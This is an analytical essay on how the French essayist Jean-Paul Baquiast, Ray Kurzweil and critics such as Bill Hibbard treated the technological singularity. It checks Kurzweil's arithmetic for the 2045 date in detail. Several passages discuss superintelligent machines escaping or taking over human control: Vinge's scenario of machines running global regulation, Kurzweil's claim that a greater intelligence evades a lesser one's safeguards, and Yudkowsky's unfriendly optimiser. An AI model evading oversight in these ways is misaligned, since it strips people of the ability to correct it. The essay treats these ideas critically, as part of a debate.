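# Jean-Paul Baquiast on the technological singularity, Ray Kurzweil and superintelligent machines

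## Who Baquiast is and what the singularity writers claimed

Jean-Paul Baquiast is a French essayist who reviewed books on science, robots and artificial intelligence (AI) for Automates Intelligents, a French-language online review he edited with Christophe Jacquemin. The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven change is too fast and too deep for people to predict or follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a wide public in 2005 with a book that put the date at 2045. Automates Intelligents had been founded five years earlier to cover robotics and AI, so Baquiast was well placed to judge the claim. His view of it is harder to establish because few of his traceable writings address it.

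### From public administration to robots

Baquiast wrote about computers and the state before turning to thinking machines. In *Les inforoutes et les administrations publiques* (1997), an article for a journal of public administration, he argued that the "information superhighways" would change relations between government, businesses and citizens. He used training policy as his example and added that the change would appear only in parts of society already moving in that direction.

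About a year later, as contrôleur d'État (state controller), he reported to Émile Zuccarelli, the minister responsible for the civil service, on how the internet would affect French administration. In that *Rapport sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies de l'information et de la communication*, he asked for at least 1 to 3 billion francs a year to equip and train officials. He also wrote that the stages of public action (finding out, deciding, carrying out, correcting) were growing shorter and starting to overlap, and that the slow rhythm of politics and law no longer suited them. So he was already thinking about accelerating change some seven years before Kurzweil's book came out, but in that passage he was describing offices and networks and didn't mention superhuman machines.

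Automates Intelligents followed in 2000. Its editors give the best account of it in Baquiast's *Mondes Mosaïques* (2015), a book review that Jacquemin co-signed. They had wanted to address the lack of writing in French on robotics and AI, but soon found that they could not separate those subjects from biology, the brain and consciousness. They then found that they needed cosmology too, since they could hardly discuss life without asking how it appears on planets like the Earth. By October 2015 they counted just under a hundred books reviewed and just under a thousand articles discussed, and they were still addressing the site's regular readers. There is no firm date for the site's end.

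Baquiast and Jacquemin write as "we", as joint editors, so a judgement in a review of this kind belongs to both of them. Only a footnote with the initials JPB is plainly Baquiast's alone.

The name Automates Intelligents also appeared on books. *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, an article about a French AI researcher, lists it as the publisher of a 2003 work by Alain Cardon on how to design a thinking machine and construct an artificial consciousness. The imprint was at least open to people who thought such a machine could be built, though it did not necessarily agree with them.

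Baquiast and Jacquemin ran a second site, Europe-solidaire, on geopolitics. Baquiast's blog on Mediapart, a French news site, held 1,215 posts in early November 2015 under the banner "Pour une Europe puissance" (for a powerful Europe). Its ten listed themes included science, the European Central Bank, China and nuclear power. In January 2015 the journal *Cahiers de Psychologie Politique* published his essay on the future of science and technology, *Sciences et technologies* (2015). The same year the Paris publisher L'Harmattan released his book *Ce monde qui vient* (2015), with the subtitle "sciences, materialism and posthumanism in the 21st century". The subtitle shows his interest in the subject but not his conclusions. Kurzweil's name does not appear in the October 2015 review.

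### Good's explosion and Vinge's window

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described the core of the idea that Kurzweil later popularised. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design a still better one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control, as quoted by the encyclopedia site EncycloSearch. Later writers often omit this condition.

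The explosion produces superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. If the first machine can be built, the first steps of the argument are hard to fault. The weak point is the claim that improvement would be explosive. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50 per cent better than itself, that one manages a further 25 per cent, the next 12.5, and so on, each gain half the last. The machines would keep improving forever, but would never be more than about 2.4 times as good as the first. Improvement runs away only if the gains don't shrink too quickly, and Good's argument gives no reason why they wouldn't. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* describes the loop as accelerating through enormous changes before the laws of physics or the theory of computation impose a limit, which assumes that the limit is very high.

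Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, named the singularity and estimated when it would happen. In 1983 he compared the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted the end of the human era and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Because he gave a twenty-five-year range and stated only his confidence in it, his forecast could hold even if he was quite wrong about any one technology.

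It also allows for several routes to superhuman intelligence. *Silicon Valley* (2010), a French account, lists four that Vinge thought possible. Computers might become more intelligent than people, or a network of computers might "wake up". People might connect their bodies to computers, or they might alter the biology of their own brains. Only the first is Good's machine. In every case, according to this account, the resulting entity would build all later machines and take over global regulation, from financial flows to transport, and humanity would enter a posthuman era. The same text says the concept became really popular in 2005, with Kurzweil.

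### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. Engineers, for example, use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Kurzweil adds a second feedback through money. A technology that improves quickly attracts investment, which pays for more research and raises the rate of growth itself. His example is the chip industry. He describes this as "double" exponential growth, and his predicted dates depend on it.

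Kurzweil agrees that every technology runs into limits. In his account, each method of solving a problem starts slowly, grows fast and then flattens out in an S-shaped curve. As it flattens, the pressure to find a replacement builds. Transistors, for example, took over when vacuum tubes stopped improving. He counts five such methods in computing so far (electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits) and joins their S-curves into one long exponential. He expected integrated circuits to slow by about 2020 and a sixth method, perhaps circuits made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend.

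The past part of that curve consists of measurements anyone can look up, such as how many calculations per second a given sum bought in 1950 or 2000. Calling the curve a "law" adds the claim that a new method will always arrive on time to replace the last. The four transitions between the five methods so far are decent evidence that a fifth transition can happen, but rather weak evidence that it must.

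### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who converses in writing with the computer and a person cannot tell which is which. He predicts that the singularity, which he defines as "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", will come in 2045. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs how he arrives at 2045 on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

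Kurzweil estimates that in the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world was spending more than 10¹¹ dollars a year on computation when he wrote, and he takes 10¹² dollars (a trillion) as a conservative figure for 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion times 1,000 dollars, so the world would add computing capacity of about 10²⁶ calculations per second in one year.

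After looking at several estimates, Kurzweil settles on 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the human brain, or 10²⁶ for ten billion brains. By his calculation, the new hardware that industry produces each year in the early 2030s would have roughly the raw capacity of the whole human race. He repeats the calculation for the mid-2040s with a much lower price for computing.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
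|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending | $10¹² | $10¹² (implied) |
| New capacity per year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity divided by all brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

The factor of a billion applies to a whole year's production. A single thousand-dollar machine of the mid-2040s would equal all human brains combined.

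The arithmetic is right, but the growth rates it implies are hard to reconcile. For the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys to rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, a billionfold increase in some thirteen years, the figure would have to double about every five months. Yet Kurzweil also expects 1,000 dollars to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, which implies only a tenfold rise in the roughly twelve years before it reaches 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s. No single trend fits both rates. The mismatch is smaller at the upper end of his range, since the reconstruction by AI Impacts puts yearly capacity in the early 2030s anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁹. At 10²⁹, 1,000 dollars would buy 10²⁰ calculations per second, and the doubling time would be about eleven months up to the early 2030s and eight months afterwards. Those rates look more like a single curve, but it would have to keep steepening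 for a quarter of a century, and this is where the 2045 date depends most on double exponential growth.

Other inputs have less effect on the predicted date. Kurzweil accepts that copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his usual figure for matching a brain's general abilities. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which at eight months each adds less than seven years. Critics of his brain estimate could therefore be right without changing the date much, as long as the trend holds.

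AI Impacts also points out that the calculation compares one year's hardware production with all existing brains, when it should count all the hardware in use. This makes little difference, because if production doubles every year, the hardware built in all earlier years adds up to only about as much as the latest year's.

The choice of threshold is a bigger issue. Kurzweil places the singularity at the point when the machines built in a year have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He holds that the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s will not yet be deep enough. But at the top of his own range, one year's machines in that decade would already have a thousand times human capacity, and he doesn't explain why a billion is enough but a thousand is not. AI Impacts suggests that the billion figure makes some sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive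 ought to have happened. On that reading, 2045 is the latest date for the singularity, though Kurzweil predicts it for that year.

### From computing power to intelligence

The claims so far concern hardware, but Kurzweil acknowledges that fast processors, however many, are not intelligent without a suitable program. He calls computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and describes the software of intelligence as even more critical.

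His own figures support this. If 1,000 dollars buys the capacity of one brain by around 2020, the remaining wait until a machine passes the Turing test in 2029 must be for software. He expects researchers to develop that software by studying the brain closely enough to copy its methods, and to have an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He argues that the resolution of brain scanning doubles each year, that the databases holding the results grow at roughly the same rate, and that working models follow closely behind the data.

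The growth rates are or could be measured, but the last step, to understanding, is an assumption on which the whole forecast depends. Resolution and database size have units. Nobody has a unit for understanding, so its growth cannot be extrapolated. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with that of hardware, which leaves open whether the software would be ready in time. He makes a similar assumption when he claims that machines will think better than people because they are more accurate and can work at full capacity without rest. Those are real advantages, but a pocket calculator has both and does not think better than people.

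Kurzweil's reconstructed calculation does not include the loop that Good described, in which machines design better machines. The date comes from prices, budgets and a count of brains. Doubts about runaway self-improvement therefore do not affect the calculation, but Kurzweil also cannot use Good's argument to defend it if the hardware trend slows. If machines did begin to improve themselves around 2029, the change could arrive well before 2045.

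Kurzweil also does not share Vinge's view that the human era will end. He expects people to add artificial parts to their brains gradually until most of their thinking is non-biological, and he insists that the resulting intelligence will still represent human civilisation. This is transhumanism, the view that technology can and should take people beyond their biological limits. He concedes that AI could get out of control. His main safeguard is for society to strengthen its own values of liberty and tolerance, because he believes machines developed within a society will reflect its values.

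## The response to Kurzweil's book, 2005 to 2009

No known review or essay by Baquiast from before 2010 discusses *The Singularity Is Near*, its French edition *Humanité 2.0* (M21, 2007), or the work of any other singularity writer. This does not show that he ignored the book, but it is unknown whether he thought during these years that progress accelerates, that machines could surpass people or that Kurzweil's dates were credible.

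Other readers left a clearer record.

### Superior machines, or only different ones

Before Kurzweil's 2005 book was published, Gérard Blanc discussed his earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in *Des ordinateurs intelligents...et conscients*, a French-language article for the futures-studies journal *Futuribles*. The earlier book forecast great advances in computing by 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. According to Blanc, Kurzweil thinks that computers will become intelligent and even conscious, and will then compete directly with human beings. He also expects them to allow people to "remake" themselves, if not quite to become immortal. Blanc asks whether machine intelligence would be superior to human intelligence or just different from it, and what role would be left for people.

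To call one intelligence superior to another, you need a scale that applies to both. Kurzweil uses calculations per second, but that measures hardware. If machine intelligence is different in kind, a machine might outperform everyone at some tasks and fail at others for decades. There would then be no particular year in which it overtook humanity, which would make the singularity hard to date.

Blanc's worry about the role left for people remains even if machines turn out to be different from people rather than superior to them, because a machine can take over a person's job by being better at that job alone. Good's intelligence explosion also requires superiority at only one thing, designing machines. A program that was hopeless at conversation but excellent at chip design and programming could still start one.

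Chess shows how someone can be right about what machines will do and badly wrong about when. Lacroix (2014) tells the story in *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l’éternité) !*, a report from Silicon Valley for the French monthly *Philosophie magazine*. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion before 1967. By the end of the 1960s no such computer was in sight, and people took them for charlatans. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

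Sceptics replied that a powerful calculator was bound to win at chess eventually, but that no computer would ever handle ordinary human language. In 2011 another IBM machine, Watson, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are often allusive or jokey. These two examples are selective, since they leave out the tasks at which machines were still failing. They count against claims that a task is permanently beyond machines, but they don't support Kurzweil's dates.

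### An event horizon on a smooth curve

*Book review* (2009), published in the journal *Industrial Robot*, calls Kurzweil's book "hardly short nor easy" but says it could be among the most important the reviewer had ever read. It describes the singularity as an "event horizon" that arrives as information technology keeps growing exponentially in price-performance, capacity and rate of adoption.

The event horizon metaphor does not fit the mathematics of exponential growth. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light escapes, and an exponential curve has no such boundary. If computing power doubles every year, it doubles in 2045 just as it does in 2044 and 2046. Progress does accelerate, since each year adds more than the one before, but this can continue indefinitely without a break. Predicting a break requires a separate claim about what happens to human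 life once machines pass a certain level, and a reader could accept all of Kurzweil's growth charts and still reject that claim.

Kurzweil argues partly from a history of the universe, which, as Lacroix recounts, he divides into epochs: physics and chemistry, then biology and DNA, then brains, then technology. The next, beginning around 2045, is the merger of technology with human intelligence. Lacroix calls the scheme strongly human-centred and providential, which seems fair. The selection of milestones is also a problem. People know far more about recent events than remote ones, and care more about them, so anyone's list of milestones will tend to cluster near the present and make history seem to be speeding up even if it isn't.

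Lacroix also reports from the book that Kurzweil was taking nearly 250 pills a day, including vitamins, hormones and aspirin, to fight ageing. Kurzweil expected people eventually to upload their minds to computers and then stay alive by making regular backups. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he has an obvious stake in the singularity not coming much later. That is a reason to check his figures carefully, but not to think them wrong.

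### Hibbard on the missing danger

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote the most searching of these early responses, though he thought the book a good one and agreed with Kurzweil about nearly everything. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) accepts that a technological revolution in intelligence is coming and that it promises enormous benefits, including an indefinite life span. He does not dispute the dates. He complains that Kurzweil describes the threats from genetic engineering and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defences, but has no comparable discussion of AI. Hibbard calls this "puzzling", and it is, given how much more Kurzweil expects of AI.

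Kurzweil does return to the matter briefly about twenty pages later. He writes that AI will be "intimately embedded in our bodies and brains" and so will reflect our values "because it will be us".

Hibbard asks, "But which of us?" He expects the wealthy and powerful to have it first and to decide whether everyone else gets it later. He adds that one could make the same argument against regulating nuclear weapons, since "we" build and control those too. The comparison is a little unfair, because Kurzweil was writing about merging with machines, not just owning them. But Hibbard's point holds without it, because a machine that becomes part of a person will serve that person's purposes, and people's purposes conflict.

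Hibbard thinks that without regulation, AI would extend existing military and economic competition and widen the gap between winners and losers, whether people used it to improve their own brains or kept it as a separate machine working for its owner. Eventually, differences in intelligence between people would be greater than those between people and their pets today. People would keep their competitive instincts and show each other different levels of respect accordingly. He wants the public to hear about this prospect, and to have a choice about it, before it arrives.

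The rapid fall in the price of computing does not by itself answer Hibbard, because the poor would not catch up if growth is exponential. Suppose the capacity that money can buy doubles every year and poorer people get each new generation five years after the rich. Everybody gains enormously, but the rich are always five doublings ahead, a factor of 32. If growth speeds up, as Kurzweil's law predicts, and capacity doubles every six months, the same five-year delay puts the rich ten doublings ahead, a factor of about a thousand. The gap therefore widens as progress accelerates, unless the delay shrinks to match. Nobody knows how intelligence scales with capacity, so it is unclear how much a thousandfold lead in hardware would matter.

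### Regulation and the values of machines

As protection, Kurzweil prefers an "open free-market system", which he considers the best way to make AI embody human values. He opposes "secretive government programs" to control it. Hibbard points out that Kurzweil took a different position on viruses. On 17 October 2005, Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

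Hibbard reads the article as favouring secret government programmes. That goes too far, because one can oppose publishing a recipe for a deadly virus without wanting the state to run a hidden laboratory. The article does show that Kurzweil would restrict information if it was dangerous enough. Hibbard believes that AI is much more dangerous than viruses or nuclear weapons. If he is right, Kurzweil should have explained why he treats AI more leniently, and the book's chapter of replies to critics does not do so. According to Hibbard, the chapter discusses whether regulation would slow or stop technological progress, but never whether AI ought to be regulated.

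Kurzweil also writes that no purely technical strategy will work against a hostile AI, because a greater intelligence will always get round the measures of a lesser one. Hibbard answers that this is false if designers build the greater intelligence so that it does not want to get round them.

I think Hibbard wins this exchange, but what he wins is a research problem.

Greater intelligence helps a machine achieve its goals but does not by itself change them, so Kurzweil's argument does not apply to a machine that does not aim to exceed its limits. The difficulty is building such a machine and confirming that its goals are the right ones while people can still correct it.

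Hibbard expects that some people will build machines that break the rules anyway. He proposes putting resources into law-abiding AIs that can help find and eliminate those machines, much as Kurzweil wants to speed up defences against engineered viruses and nanotechnology. He admits that this would be very difficult. If many machines improve at a similar pace, the defenders have a chance of keeping up. But if Good was right and one machine can pull far ahead by redesigning itself, success depends largely on whether that machine is law-abiding.

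In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, described a danger that could arise even if nobody broke the rules. In Lacroix's summary, Yudkowsky argued that people will use AI to optimise many parts of society, and that some optimisations are not friendly. For example, a society without old or disabled people might perform better by macroeconomic measures. A machine whose only goal was performance would have no reason to protect them, so its designers have to build ethics into its decisions.

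When Lacroix visited in 2014, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should always act on what people at the time believe to be good. An Athenian of the fourth century BC could not have written laws that would suit the present, because he would not have condemned slavery, and people today are no better placed to write rules for two thousand years ahead. Lacroix asked what would happen in a totalitarian state where a consensus had formed around genocide. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's hope that machines will absorb the values of the society around them, because they would absorb a bad society's values just as readily.

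## Superintelligent machines as threat or opportunity, from 2010

In October 2015 Baquiast and Jacquemin wrote that robots might soon be able to compete with human beings. They made the remark in passing, in their review of *Mondes Mosaïques*, a book about what stars, cities, living things and robots have in common. They never mention the singularity or superintelligence in the review.

That is a narrow basis for judging whether Baquiast saw such machines as a threat. No text of his has been found on Kurzweil's move to Google in 2012, Cardon's artificial consciousness, or *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that people might lose control of a machine far more intelligent than they are. Baquiast's essay on the future of science and technology and his book *Ce monde qui vient*, both from 2015, are the most likely places to find a fuller view.

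### The mosaic

*Mondes Mosaïques* is by the astrophysicist Jean Audouze, the neurobiologist and philosopher Georges Chapouthier, the architect Denis Laming and the AI and robotics specialist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer. According to the publisher's summary, which Baquiast and Jacquemin reprint above their own comments, stars, cities, organisms and robots all grow more complex in two ways. The first is Darwinian, with selection leading to better adaptation. In the second, which Chapouthier likens to a mosaic, units of similar complexity first sit side by side and then become parts of a larger structure. This structure can do more than any of its parts, though each part keeps some independence. The reviewers explain the image with the mosaics of antiquity, in which slightly different tiles make up figures and the figures make up larger patterns.

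The summary uses "autonomy" for the autonomy of a part within a whole, such as a cell in a body. People who worry about autonomous machines usually mean machines that act without their owners' consent. The mosaic image has no clear implication for that worry, because it fits robots becoming tiles in a pattern that people design as well as it fits the reverse.

According to the publisher's summary, the brain is built on the same foundations as the rest of the universe, so it can take in the universe's laws and use them to create cities or artificial intelligence. If so, it is hard to see what would prevent a machine from thinking. The reviewers' own philosophy suggests the same, since they call materialism inseparable from the scientific method. A materialist has no obvious reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. Baquiast and Jacquemin do not draw that conclusion in the review,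 and they could not use materialism to predict when machines might get that far.

Nobody could read a rate of progress from the mosaic either, because it covers both stars, which develop over millions or billions of years, and robots, which engineers have developed in decades. The Darwinian half of the scheme is also looser than it sounds. Darwinian selection needs things that get copied with variations. Engineers copy and vary robot designs, but stars do not pass on their traits in anything like that way.

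### Robots as competitors

Baquiast and Jacquemin make the remark about competition while complaining about narrow specialists. They write that roboticists naturally draw on biology and neuroscience to design ever more effective machines, "pouvant peut-être prochainement concurrencer l'homme" (perhaps soon able to compete with man), and that biologists have to consider the origins of life in the universe. But they say that few of either, at least in France, connect their work with both cosmology and architecture, as the four authors do.

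"Compete" is a much weaker word than "surpass", and the reviewers don't mention machines that design better machines, which Good's intelligence explosion requires. They apparently took near-term progress in robotics seriously, since they write "soon", but they qualify it with "perhaps" and give no date. The remark reads like a general impression of where robotics was heading, with no sign of a theory of acceleration behind it.

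In it, Baquiast and Jacquemin also don't mention lost jobs, military robots or machines that escape control, and they don't promise longer lives or greater wealth. But they write warmly about the field itself, saying that Oudeyer has excelled in it and that the book is what they had wished for as editors.

The dangers they do describe come from humans. At the end of the review they write of a planet suffering from "désastreuses luttes d'intérêts" (disastrous conflicts of interest), whose development may be catastrophic if nobody acts. They also worry about religious beliefs that deny most of what science has established, which they see in almost all of the Muslim world and among American evangelicals. In the footnote that carries his initials, Baquiast supports this with a story from the day before. He had lent the book to a devout Muslim who worked in computing and was good at his job, but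 the man opened it and gave it straight back because the Prophet had never said such things. The story is not evidence about a whole religion, but it does suggest that Baquiast did not expect technical skill to bring a scientific outlook.

Hibbard also began from conflicting human interests, and he argued that AI would intensify those conflicts. Baquiast and Jacquemin were aware of both the struggle between interests and the increasing capability of machines, but they do not connect the two in this review. They do not say who would own the robots or who would gain from the competition.

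Their remedy is for scientists to look for fundamental laws that connect the disciplines and to build a picture of the universe that is "certes hypothétique, mais globale" (hypothetical, admittedly, but comprehensive). They recommend the book to students of both science and literature, and write that only people who can abandon present habits of thought will survive. This remedy might help against dogma, but it seems a weak answer to conflicts of interest, because two governments can agree about cosmology and still fight over a border.

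### The singularity as myth or pseudoscience

Later French-language critics addressed the singularity directly. Ganascia (2017) called it a myth in the title of *Le mythe de la Singularité* and asked in the subtitle whether people should fear artificial intelligence. Someone who thinks the singularity is a myth can still fear AI, since a machine can put people out of work or help one army defeat another without runaway growth in intelligence. The 2015 remark about robots competing with people would therefore still hold even if Kurzweil were completely refuted.

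Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, liken the singularity advocates' use of scientific language to pseudoscience. This criticism is strongest where Kurzweil treats understanding of the brain as if it grew at a measurable rate. It is weaker against his prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, because that could prove plainly wrong, a risk pseudoscience usually avoids. Leroux and Larivée also define the singularity by a sudden leap that takes AI past human intelligence. Kurzweil bases his forecast on a smooth curve, so an argument against sudden leaps would leave much of it unaffected.

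In the review, Baquiast and Jacquemin also mention pseudoscience, which they say has always existed, alongside the religious beliefs that worried them more. They give no examples of pseudoscience, so it is unclear whether they would have included the singularity.
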